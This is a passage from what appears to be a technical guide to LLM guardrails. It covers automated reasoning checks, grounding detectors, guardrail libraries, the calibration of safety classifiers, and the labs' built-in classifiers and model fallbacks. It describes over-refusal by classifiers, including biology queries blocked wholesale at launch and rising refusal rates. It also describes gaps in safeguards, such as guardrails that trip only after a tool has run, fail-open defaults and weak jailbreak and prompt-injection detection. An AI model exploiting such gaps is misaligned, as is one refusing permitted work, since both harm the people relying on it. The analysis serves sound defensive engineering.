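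`SATISFIABLE` is often the most useful finding, because it comes with one scenario in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in low season. Pensioners get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies at the end. A pensioner with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in low season. Under these rules she would pay $35.75, so a chatbot answers no. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Although using them reduces her discount to 25%, $15 of credit costs only $9 and brings the total down to about $35.34. The solver found this option, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the "no" to be correct.

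The service also returns a confidence between 0 and 1. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslation* defines it as certainty about the logical translation, not about whether the answer is correct. The score is the share of translation models whose versions agree in meaning, so a finding of `INVALID` with a confidence of 1.0 means that all the models' translations agreed and the solver proved the answer wrong. The developer can set the minimum agreement required, and translations below that level produce `TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS`. An and colleagues describe a default of agreement among all three models. With three models, the only possible levels are one third, two thirds and 1, so thresholds of 0.7 and 0.95 would have the same effect.

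AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the checks as operating "in detect mode only", meaning that they report findings but don't block answers. AWS recommends withholding an `INVALID` answer, but the shop's own software has to withhold it or send the broken rules back to the model for another attempt. The checks work only in US English and only on complete replies, not on text as it streams.

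A reply with several claims gets several findings, and AWS takes the worst as the overall result. It ranks `TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS` as worse than `INVALID`. So if one claim is unclear and another is provably wrong, the overall result is "ambiguous", and a developer who reads only that result will miss the error.

### How errors get past an exact solver

The solver's proof is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. If the shop uploads the old refund page, the rules will contain the 30-day figure, and the service will mark the false answer `VALID` and cite the rule that supports it. AWS generates a fidelity report for each set of rules, which scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it, but rules built from an outdated document could still get perfect scores on both.

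Language models can also make mistakes when they extract the rules. A rule without an "if" is particularly risky. AWS gives the example of a parental leave policy in which the rule is just `eligibleForParentalLeave`, which makes every employee eligible. The check would then return `IMPOSSIBLE` for an answer that correctly tells an employee she isn't eligible.

Translation at the time of the answer is another weak point. AWS says its accuracy depends most on the descriptions that developers write for each variable. If the description of `tenureMonths` doesn't explain that years need converting, the models may fail to turn "2 years" into 24. Using several models catches mistakes when their translations differ, but if they all misread a sentence the same way, the confidence is 1.0. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Sequent-Prover* when they trained models to write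 logic programs and test them with a solver. A program can run and still misstate the question, so they measured the quality of the programs separately from whether the answers were right.

Some of the text may never reach the solver. In AWS's example, a student claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake, the result may be `VALID`. The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but the developer has to look for it.

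The solver also uses the customer's statements as premises without checking them. If she writes that the mug came 10 days ago when it came 40 days ago, the proof still succeeds, even though the premise is false. To avoid this, the shop would have to take the delivery date from its own records.

### How accurate are the checks?

AWS claimed in *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024), its launch post for contextual grounding, that its guardrails filter "over 75%" of hallucinated responses in RAG and summarisation. The post names no dataset, model or threshold for that figure. It also gives no false positive rate, without which the claim means little.

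The evidence for Automated Reasoning checks is much more detailed. An and colleagues report "soundness" above 99%. They define soundness as 1 minus the share of all decisions in which the service wrongly declared an answer valid, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. Their test had 1,689 items, of which 1,131 were valid. At the default setting, the service wrongly approved 10 items, so soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.

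In the same test, the service recognised only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9%. Ten of its 179 approvals were wrong, about 1 in 18. A single Claude Sonnet 4.5 model with extended thinking, asked to judge the answers, recognised 55% of the valid ones, and about 1 in 14 of its approvals was wrong. The solver-based service made far fewer wrong approvals (10 against 49), mainly because it approved so few answers. This may suit a bank that sends every answer the service doesn't approve to staff, but a shop that showed customers only `VALID` answers would withhold most of its correct replies. The paper's "false positive rate" of 1.8% is the share of invalid answers that the service approved. For a guardrail, such approvals would normally count as false negatives.

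Most outside tests of grounding detectors come from companies that sell competing detectors. In *HalluMix*, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on about 6,500 examples, half of them hallucinated. Their own company's product ranked first, with 82% accuracy.

| Detector | Accuracy | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 78.4% | 79.5% | About 22% |
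| Google Vertex AI | 72.7% | 91.5% | About 45% |

The last column is derived from the published precision and recall. Azure couldn't process 304 of the longest examples, which probably raised its score. Google's result depends on the cut-off of 0.5 that Emery and colleagues chose. Azure was less accurate than Google on summaries of government reports (50% against 88%) but more accurate on summaries of dialogues (92% against 61%).

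Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* (2026) used harder material. Seven models answered 69 questions from healthcare professionals using official European drug documents, and human annotators marked every unsupported passage. Six detectors, including those from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, classified between 53.6% and 62.3% of the 483 answers correctly. Amazon's Bedrock scored highest, helped by a threshold chosen to give it the best result on the test data. About 45% of the answers contained unsupported passages, so flagging none would have been right about 55% of the time, more often than the weakest detector. Microsoft's Azure could handle only 294 of the answers because of its limit on source length. Blue Guardrails reports 94.4% for its own product, a figure that needs independent confirmation.

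Azure did even worse in an undated test by another vendor, Shelf. *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations* shuffled 250 of 1,000 answers so that they no longer matched their questions. Azure flagged 88 of the 250 shuffled answers, or 35%, and 33 of the 750 unshuffled answers. It caught less than half the share of hallucinations that it caught in *HalluMix*, so the shop can't use either test to predict how Azure would perform on its own customers' questions.

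The shop would also see a different mix of answers. If 50 of every 1,000 replies were unsupported and Azure performed as it did in *HalluMix*, it would catch about 40 of them and wrongly flag about 210 faithful replies. Staff who reviewed the flagged replies would find that about one in six was unsupported.

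## What do guardrail libraries and open-weight safety classifiers do?

A guardrail library controls when checks run and what happens when one fails, while a safety classifier classifies text or actions as acceptable or not. The vendors' hosted filters do both jobs (see "What do the vendors' content filters compute and return?"), but a developer can also build a guardrail from separate parts. Anyone can download an open-weight classifier and run it on their own machines, which lets them read the probabilities behind each label.

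Suppose a customer insults the shop's assistant. The library sends the message to the classifier, which returns a score of 0.82 for "unsafe" (an invented figure). Because this exceeds the developer's threshold, say 0.7, the library sends a fixed apology or stops with an error. Another classifier might score the message differently, and another library might not run the check until after the assistant has acted.

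The product names are easy to confuse. NVIDIA makes both NeMo Guardrails, a library, and NemoGuard, a classifier. OpenAI Guardrails is separate software from the guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and Guardrails AI is an unrelated company.

### NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA calls its checks rails. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds, which run at different stages.

| Rail | When it runs | Possible use at the shop |
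|---|---|---|
| Input | Before the model sees the message | Mask a card number |
| Retrieval | After a document search | Drop an outdated refund page |
| Dialog | During the conversation | Answer refund questions with a fixed text |
| Execution | Around a tool call | Check the order number and the result of the cancellation |
| Output | After the model has replied | Remove another customer's address |

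Dialog rails, the most unusual of these, work on a message's "canonical form", a short standard label for what somebody said. "Can I send this mug back?" and "What's your returns policy?" might both become "ask about refunds". The developer writes rules for these labels in Colang, NVIDIA's language for dialogue flows. According to NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a dialog rail can determine whether to run an action, ask the model for the next step or use a predefined response.

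With a predefined refund text, the model never writes the number of days, so it can't write 30 by mistake. The shop still has to keep the text up to date, and the software can attach the wrong label to a question.

An execution rail can serve as an execution gate, but it checks only what the developer programs it to check. If it tests only whether "123" is a valid order number, it will let the former flatmate cancel the order.

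### Guardrails AI

Guardrails AI calls each check a validator, and the developer chooses what each validator does when text fails the check. Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* shows what happens when a toxic-language validator rejects a model's reply of "damn you!"

| Action | What the application receives |
|---|---|
| `REASK` | A new reply, after the library has sent the model the error message |
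| `FIX` | "you!" |
| `FILTER` | Nothing |
| `REFRAIN` | Nothing |
| `NOOP` | "damn you!" |
| `EXCEPTION` | An error |
| `FIX_REASK` | "you!" if it passes a second check, otherwise a new reply |

`FILTER` and `REFRAIN` differ when the reply has several fields. If the assistant returns an order number and a rude note, `FILTER` removes only the note, but `REFRAIN` withholds the whole reply.

Automatically deleting a word can leave a useless sentence, such as "you!", and some validators offer no automatic fix. Asking the model again usually gives better text but requires another call. Guardrails AI's *Error remediation* recommends raising exceptions in complex applications, because the developer's code can then handle each type of failure differently.

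The library logs every failure, whichever action is chosen. With `NOOP`, it only logs them, so a company could truthfully claim to check every reply for toxic language while still sending toxic replies to customers.

### OpenAI Guardrails

OpenAI Guardrails replaces the client, the code an application uses to call a model, with a version that also runs checks. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, preflight checks run before the model call, input checks run alongside it, and output checks run on the model's response. The built-in checks look for personal data, unwanted web addresses and off-topic prompts, among other things. One calls OpenAI's hosted moderation endpoint.

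A check that finds a violation triggers a "tripwire", which by default raises an exception instead of returning the reply. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a developer can set `suppress_tripwire` to true to receive the results and handle violations in their own code.

The jailbreak check asks a language model to judge the conversation. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* lists the returned fields, which include `flagged`, `confidence` and `threshold`. The `confidence` field is the model's confidence that the conversation is a jailbreak attempt. The model writes this number as part of its output, so it may have the same problems as the other written percentages discussed in "Does the available confidence track whether the answer is right?".

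OpenAI suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7 and raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 if the check flags too many harmless prompts. Its own benchmark of 4,000 conversations, half of them jailbreak attempts, suggests that this won't always work.

| Judging model | AUROC | Precision when catching 90% | Share caught at a 1% false positive rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 100% | 3.0 s |
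| GPT-5 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 99.7% | 7.4 s |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 0.928 | 0.968 | 0% | 1.5 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.813 | 0.832 | 0% | 7.1 s |

The default model catches no jailbreaks at any threshold that wrongly flags at most 1% of harmless conversations. Some harmless conversations must therefore have scored as high as the most obvious attacks. When the model catches 90% of attacks, its precision of 0.968 implies that it also flags about 3% of harmless conversations. GPT-4.1 does far better with the same library and instructions, but takes twice as long.

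GPT-4.1 generated the harmless conversations, which may have made them easier for it to recognise. Real customers could trigger more false alarms.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a second check, which tests whether a tool call fits what the user asked for. In OpenAI's example, someone asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the assistant tries to look it up and also wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient. The check returns a confidence that the action is "misaligned" with the user's goal. It would probably let the flatmate cancel order 123, because that is exactly what the flatmate asked for.

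This check also scored zero at a 1% false positive rate with three of the four models. But its test had only 97 harmless examples, so a single false alarm puts the rate above 1%. This makes it weaker evidence of a problem than the jailbreak result.

### A guardrail that trips too late

In OpenAI's Agents SDK (software development kit), a library for building agents, guardrails are functions that the developer writes. An input guardrail receives the user's message and returns `tripwireTriggered` as true or false. If the value is true, the run stops with an error. The function can call any classifier or none.

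The SDK follows the returned value even when the developer has made a mistake. OpenAI's *Guardrails* includes a sample that should stop requests for help with maths homework, but the sample triggers the tripwire when the classifier labels the message as *not* homework, so it would let homework through and stop everything else. OpenAI gives a corrected version in its guide to guardrails and human review.

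By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent. This saves time, but the agent may use a tool before the guardrail finishes. In the following example, the guardrail takes 1.5 seconds, as OpenAI's default jailbreak check does, and the agent's times are invented.

| Time | Guardrail | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Starts checking the message | Starts working on the message |
| 0.9 s | Still checking | Requests the cancellation of order 123 |
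| 1.1 s | Still checking | The shop's software cancels the order |
| 1.5 s | Trips | Stops with an error |

The order stays cancelled. The customer may see only a notice that the assistant can't help, and a developer who finds "blocked" in the log could assume that nothing happened.

Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the agent wait for the guardrail, which prevents this but adds 1.5 seconds to every request. The shop could use parallel checks for an agent that only answers questions and blocking checks for one that can cancel orders.

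The parallel input checks in OpenAI Guardrails carry less risk when the shop runs the tools itself. The exception replaces the model's response, so the shop's software never receives the request to cancel. Tools on OpenAI's servers, such as web search, may already have run.

The Agents SDK also skips some guardrails when several agents share a task. Input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer. If a reception agent hands the customer to a refunds agent, the refunds agent's input guardrails don't run. OpenAI recommends putting a check on the tool itself in such cases (see "Which fixed rules and human approvals decide whether a tool call runs?").

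### When the check itself fails

If a check in OpenAI Guardrails can't run, the library continues by default and reports `tripwire_triggered=False`, the same value it reports for a harmless message. If a developer mistypes the name of the judging model, for example, every jailbreak check fails to run, every message passes, and the dashboard shows no violations.

OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", although engineers would usually call it failing open. The stricter alternative, `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, raises an exception when a check can't run. The developer would then notice the typing error at the first message, but an outage of the judging model would also stop the assistant from answering unless the application handled the exception. Strict mode makes no difference to checks that run normally.

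For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to block an action if its review times out or is unavailable. The same rule would suit the shop's cancellations, but a question about opening hours could go through without a review.

Chat history can cause a different kind of failure. If the application saves a message before the guardrail has checked it, a blocked message stays in the history and goes to the model again on every later turn. OpenAI tells developers to save messages only after they pass. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* warns of a related problem with its filter, which reads the whole conversation. Once the filter has flagged one message, such as a customer swearing, every later message also fails, even an apology, and the customer would have to start a new chat.

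### Fixed categories and written policies

Four open-weight classifiers illustrate the main designs.

| Classifier | Developer | Sizes (billions of parameters) | What it judges text against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 | A list of hazard categories |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2, 9, 27 | A written standard for a type of harm |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 8 | Built-in criteria or the developer's own |
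| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20, 120 | A policy the developer writes |

Llama Guard labels text "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category of any violation, such as violent crimes. The first version had six categories, and Llama Guard 3 used 13 from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The categories appear in the model's prompt, so a developer can edit them. But *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta trained and tested the models on the same set of categories. Good results on that set don't show that the models would follow a new one.

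gpt-oss-safeguard takes its policy at run time. *CourtGuard* (2026) tested the smaller version by putting the safety policy in the developer's message and the conversation to be judged in the user's message. A shop could write a policy against discussing competitors' prices and change it the next day without retraining anything.

Letting users write the policy also makes the classifier's accuracy harder to state, because accuracy depends on the policy. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing classifier, tested the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard with rules that the paper's researchers had written to label their own training data. It scored between 71.5 and 90.8 on seven measures, with an average of 81.8. It could score higher or lower under the shop's policy.

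Granite Guardian combines the two approaches. It has built-in criteria for harm, unsupported answers and faulty tool calls, and developers can add their own in plain language. In IBM's example of a custom criterion, the model flags a message for personal information because it contains a social security number. IBM tells developers to test custom criteria before relying on them. IBM has trained and tested the model only in English.

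The classifier answers "yes" when the text meets the criterion. *GraniteGuardian*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a library that treats every "yes" as a violation. If a developer entered the criterion "the reply is polite", the library would therefore reject polite replies.

Granite Guardian's test for tool calls looks for errors in the call. In IBM's example, the classifier flags a call in which the model supplies a field named `video_id` instead of the `aweme_id` field the tool expects. A correctly written call to cancel someone else's order would contain no such error.

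### A score from one token

Most of these classifiers are language models that write their verdict as a word. Just before writing it, the model has a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The developer can take the logits for "unsafe" (*u*) and "safe" (*s*) and convert them into a probability:

P(unsafe) = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*))

If *u* is 2.0 and *s* is 0.5, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result. The method also works with logprobs, and for classifiers whose labels are "yes" and "no", the developer can use those words instead.

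The formula ignores every token except "safe" and "unsafe". If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.009, "safe" 0.001 and an unrelated word 0.99, the score is still 0.90. The developer should check that the two labels together have most of the probability, because a badly formatted prompt can produce a score that looks reliable but isn't.

IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* says the model's risk score indicates severity, with 0 to 0.3 low, 0.4 to 0.7 medium and 0.8 to 1.0 high. But a score calculated from "yes" and "no" measures how strongly the model favours "yes" rather than severity, so a mild insult could score 0.99. The bands also leave some scores, such as 0.35, without a label.

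The score is less informative when the classifier reasons before it answers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared two guards for text and images. One wrote only a label, and its scores had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%. The other reasoned first, and 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1 because its reasoning had already determined the label. So many items had the same score that no threshold could separate them, and at a 1% false positive rate the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

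gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons before it gives a verdict, so its scores may have the same weakness. Granite Guardian lets the developer choose between a quick verdict and a reasoned one, so someone who needs an adjustable threshold should probably start with the quick one.

### Are the scores calibrated?

The 4.3% result is unusually good. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied the two-logit formula to nine open-weight classifiers. The lowest average ECEs were 14.4% on user prompts and 11.4% on model responses, from different classifiers. Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on responses.

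Most of Llama Guard 3's verdicts on one set of prompts had a confidence above 90%, including many that were wrong. Its expected calibration error ranged from 7.6% to 33.4% across sets of prompts, so a developer can't assume that 90% confidence means the same thing on new data.

One experiment suggests that some of the errors occur because a classifier's rating of a response partly reflects the safety of the prompt. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every response with a blank space, and had the classifiers rate the response. A blank response is harmless after any prompt, but Llama Guard 3 gave it an average 62.9% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and only 16.4% after an unsafe one. A guardrail with this fault could block the assistant's polite refusal because the customer had made a threat.

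The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by a number *T* before applying the formula. With *T* = 2, the logits of 2.0 and 0.5 become 1.0 and 0.25, and the score falls from 0.82 to 0.68. The label remains "unsafe" if the threshold is 0.5, but a library with a threshold of 0.7 would now let the message through. A developer who recalibrates the scores therefore also has to reset the threshold.

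Contextual calibration measures a classifier's bias by having it score an empty input, then corrects for that bias. Llama Guard 3, for example, gives a single space a 90.5% probability of being safe.

| Llama Guard 3 | Average ECE, prompts | Average ECE, responses |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.1% | 24.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 16.1% | 22.0% |
| Contextual calibration | 15.4% | 30.6% |

Neither correction helped much, and one made the scores for responses worse. Liu and colleagues chose the temperature on one dataset and used it on all the others. A developer with labelled examples from their own customers may get better results.

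Further training has helped more. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to judge different wordings of the same text more consistently. This cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%, but the lowest ECE for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 was still 23%. The Granite Guardian models were already fairly well calibrated and remained so.

Two papers from 2026 change what the classifier estimates. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how well each label explains the text. It hides some words of a message and tries to reconstruct them twice, once assuming the message is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The log-likelihoods of the two reconstructions replace *s* and *u* in the formula. If they are −42 for safe and −40 for unsafe, the score is 0.88. LLaDA-Guard's average ECE was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard,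 one of the most accurate conventional classifiers.

Soon after the main model starts writing a response, *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the risk that the response will become unsafe. Each training target is the fraction of sampled continuations that turn out to be harmful. For example, 3 harmful continuations out of 10 would give a target of 0.3. The method needs the main model's token probabilities, which developers mostly can't get from commercial reasoning models.

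LLaDA-Guard's scores would be far too high for a shop that gets few unsafe messages, because its formula assumes that safe and unsafe messages are equally common. If only 1 message in 1,000 is unsafe, a message that scores 0.88 has about a 0.7% chance of being unsafe.

### Missed harm and over-blocking

Lek and colleagues also compared LLaDA-Guard's accuracy with that of other open-weight classifiers. The table gives the average F1 over six datasets, with 0.5 as the threshold for "unsafe". F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is the share of harmful items caught. The last column comes from a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

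| Classifier | Average F1 | Average AUPRC | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9% | 92.7% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8% | 94.1% | 19.8% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 82.3% | 90.6% | 26.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1% | 87.3% | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 75.8% | 84.1% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 74.6% | 87.7% | 10.2% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 70.1% | 81.4% | 72.1% |
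| ShieldGemma 27B | 35.7% | 71.8% | 2.0% |

The newer Llama Guard 4 did slightly worse than Llama Guard 3 on all three measures, and the largest ShieldGemma had less than half the F1 of the 9-billion-parameter version. A developer can't assume that a newer or larger version will work better. The test used Granite Guardian models older than version 4.1 and left out gpt-oss-safeguard. Lek and colleagues built the classifier at the top of the table, so an independent test would be more convincing.

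ShieldGemma 27B rarely flags harmless prompts, but it probably misses most of the harmful ones. Granite Guardian 2B flags nearly three quarters of the harmless prompts. The test's organisers chose prompts that are easy to misjudge, so false-alarm rates would be much lower on ordinary messages. But a shop that sells insect spray and kitchen knives would often receive prompts like those in the test.

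Classifiers miss some harmful content because of where the threshold is set. On one set of responses, the smallest ShieldGemma had an F1 of only 26%. If at least half of its flags were correct, it caught no more than about 18% of the unsafe responses. Yet its AUPRC on the same set was 91%, so it usually gave unsafe responses higher scores than safe ones. Most of the unsafe responses scored below the threshold of 0.5, and a lower threshold would have caught many more.

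The right threshold depends on the shop's own messages. OpenAI Guardrails includes an evaluation tool to help choose it. The developer supplies a file of sample conversations, each marked with the checks it should trigger, and the tool compares these marks with the checks each conversation actually triggers.

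## What do the labs' built-in safety classifiers do, and what does the caller see?

The labs' built-in safety classifiers stop a model from helping with dangerous subjects, mainly biological weapons and cyberattacks. The caller often learns that a request was blocked, and sometimes the subject, but not how close the decision was. Anthropic and OpenAI run these checks themselves, so customers can't adjust them, unlike the content filters described earlier.

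### Four ways to limit an answer

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant how to make one of its garden pesticides more poisonous. The provider can limit the answer in four ways.

The model may refuse because it was trained to. It writes something like "I can't help with that", which reaches the shop's software as ordinary text. A separate classifier may also stop the response, even if the model was about to answer. Or the provider may pass the request to a less capable model, known as a fallback, which may answer or refuse. The provider may also restrict an account that keeps sending such requests, which can affect later questions that another customer could ask freely.

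OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes layered safeguards that combine trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection that runs after the conversation.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic calls its design a Constitutional Classifier. The "constitution" is a set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model uses the rules to write examples of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifier on those examples. To cover a new subject, staff can write new rules instead of collecting thousands of real requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers used rules about chemical weapons to train one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, since a harmless-looking question can still get a dangerous answer.

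On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), saves computation by checking in two stages. A linear probe first monitors every exchange as the model writes. In its basic form, a probe computes

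score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is a list of numbers from inside the model (its activations), *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed *h* to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no work. Only exchanges that the probe flags go to a second classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

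If the probe adds *c*ₚ of computation to every exchange, the second classifier adds *c*ₛ to each exchange it checks, and the probe escalates a share *e* of exchanges, the average overhead is *c*ₚ + *e* × *c*ₛ. With invented figures of 0.1% for *c*ₚ, 25% for *c*ₛ and 2% for *e*, the overhead is 0.6%, compared with 25% if the second classifier checked everything. A false alarm from the probe wastes only a little computation, because the second classifier can still clear the exchange. A miss is more serious, because the second classifier never checks that exchange. The provider therefore has a reason to make the probe very sensitive.

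Of the systems compared, the final one had the lowest computing overhead, and testers found the fewest serious weaknesses in it per thousand attempts. It refused 0.05% of production queries. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals was lower. But most people never ask about dangerous subjects, so a virologist could be refused far more often than average. The 0.05% also can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.38 points, which measured extra refusals per conversation.

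### How Claude's safeguards block more than they need to

Anthropic's products have blocked more than the research figures might suggest. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a fallback, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with advanced safety safeguards*. That upper limit is 100 times the research figure of 0.05%, although a session can contain many queries and Fable's safeguards cover several subjects.

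Many of the wrong blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Useful and dangerous biology can be hard to separate. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

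In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 can now answer more questions about symptoms and lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't say what share of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes or how much harmful content the new classifier misses.

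Engadget's *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model* quotes Anthropic as saying it expects the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same two-stage design for detecting cyberattacks. A probe screens all traffic, and a second model judges what the probe flags. The decision to block combines both results. The safeguards allow a search for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but block the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique. Anthropic accepts that the safeguards will block some harmless work, and expects this to happen less often with Fable 5.1 than it did with Fable 5 at launch, but more often than with Opus 5.

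Text the user didn't write can trigger a block. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and data from connected tools. If the shop's assistant opened a security bulletin while fixing the website, the bulletin could trigger a fallback even though the request was harmless.

### Reading a refusal from Claude

On Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the caller receives a classifier's refusal as a successful response with `stop_reason: "refusal"`. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five values for the `category` field.

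| Category | What the request involves | Billed if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Cyber harm, such as writing malware | No |
| `bio` | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Getting the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of Anthropic's usage policy | No |

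The response also has an `explanation` in plain language, which Anthropic tells developers to display but not to use in program logic, because the wording can change. Both fields can be empty when a refusal fits no named category. The fields don't include a score or threshold.

Refusals are easy to miss in monitoring because a refused request still counts as successful. A dashboard that counts only server errors would show no problem even if the assistant refused every customer. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the model refuses at "materially higher" rates than earlier Claude models and tells customers to plan for refusals as a normal outcome.

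A refusal can also arrive partway through an answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial output when this happens. As with a guardrail that trips too late, discarding the output doesn't undo a tool call that the shop's software has already carried out.

### When another Claude model answers

Developers using Anthropic's API have to turn on fallback. If they set `fallbacks` to `"default"`, Anthropic chooses a substitute model based on which model refused and the category of the refusal. Anthropic recommends no substitute for the `reasoning_extraction` category, so those refusals stand. Developers can also name up to three substitutes themselves. Haiku 5.5 doesn't support `fallbacks`, so the developer's own software has to retry the request.

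The response includes the name of the model that answered and a `fallback` block with the names of both models and the category that caused the switch. Anthropic doesn't publish the default routing for each model, so a developer using Opus 5.5 has to check the response to learn which substitute Anthropic chose.

After a switch, Anthropic remembers the choice for about an hour and can send later messages directly to the substitute, to avoid paying for another attempt that would probably fail. For example, if a customer's question about pesticides triggers a switch, the weaker model may also answer her next question about delivery times, even though that question is harmless. The second response has no `fallback` block, because no model refused the question. The developer can still find the substitute's name in the `model` field and a `fallback_message` entry in the usage data.

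### OpenAI's safe completions and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI trains its models to give "safe completions". Older refusal training taught a model to judge the request and either answer or decline. Safe-completion training focuses on whether the answer is safe, so the model can help with the harmless part of a question. The shop's assistant could explain how to store the pesticide and what to do after an accidental exposure, without explaining how to make it stronger.

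OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the share of the model's responses and actions that don't break the company's safety policies. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, so OpenAI also tests how often the model refuses harmless requests. Astra responded safely to 97.0% of biology prompts that could serve good or bad purposes, up from 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it refused 2.2% of harmless biology prompts, twice the older model's rate.

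Other checks run while Astra is answering biology and cyber questions. A fast classifier finds messages on these subjects and passes them to a "safety reasoner", a model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which compares the response with a list of threats and blocks high-risk responses. For riskier uses, OpenAI also has classifiers that read Astra's activations. If they detect signs of harmful content, the text stops appearing while another check runs, and then either resumes or ends.

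SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra in a configuration with safeguards. The results show a clear trade-off.

| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got through | 33.8% | 17.1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 4.7% |

The share of harmful requests that got through fell by about half, but harmless requests were refused almost five times as often. SecureBio decided which requests should be refused, so some of the apparent misses may be requests that OpenAI's policy allows.

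For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI can also turn on a stricter version of Astra's trained behaviour, which refuses most cyber requests that could be used for either attack or defence. It can add monitoring, restrict access to advanced capabilities, or suspend the account. A business can attach a safety identifier to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the whole business.

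OpenAI's best-known rerouting system in ChatGPT, which it began testing in September 2025, sent emotionally sensitive messages to a reasoning model that OpenAI considered better suited to them. Anthropic's fallback has a different purpose, which is to switch to a model less able to help with a dangerous task.

### What each provider returns

Google's `generateContent` interface has listed a separate finish reason, `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, for forbidden material stopped by Gemini's fixed blocks, which developers can't turn off. A developer who sees it can tell that changing the adjustable filters won't help, but not which rule the content broke.

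| Safeguard | What the caller gets | Score or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal written by the model | Ordinary text, or a refusal item in some interfaces | None |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Stop reason, category and explanation, though the last two can be empty | None listed |
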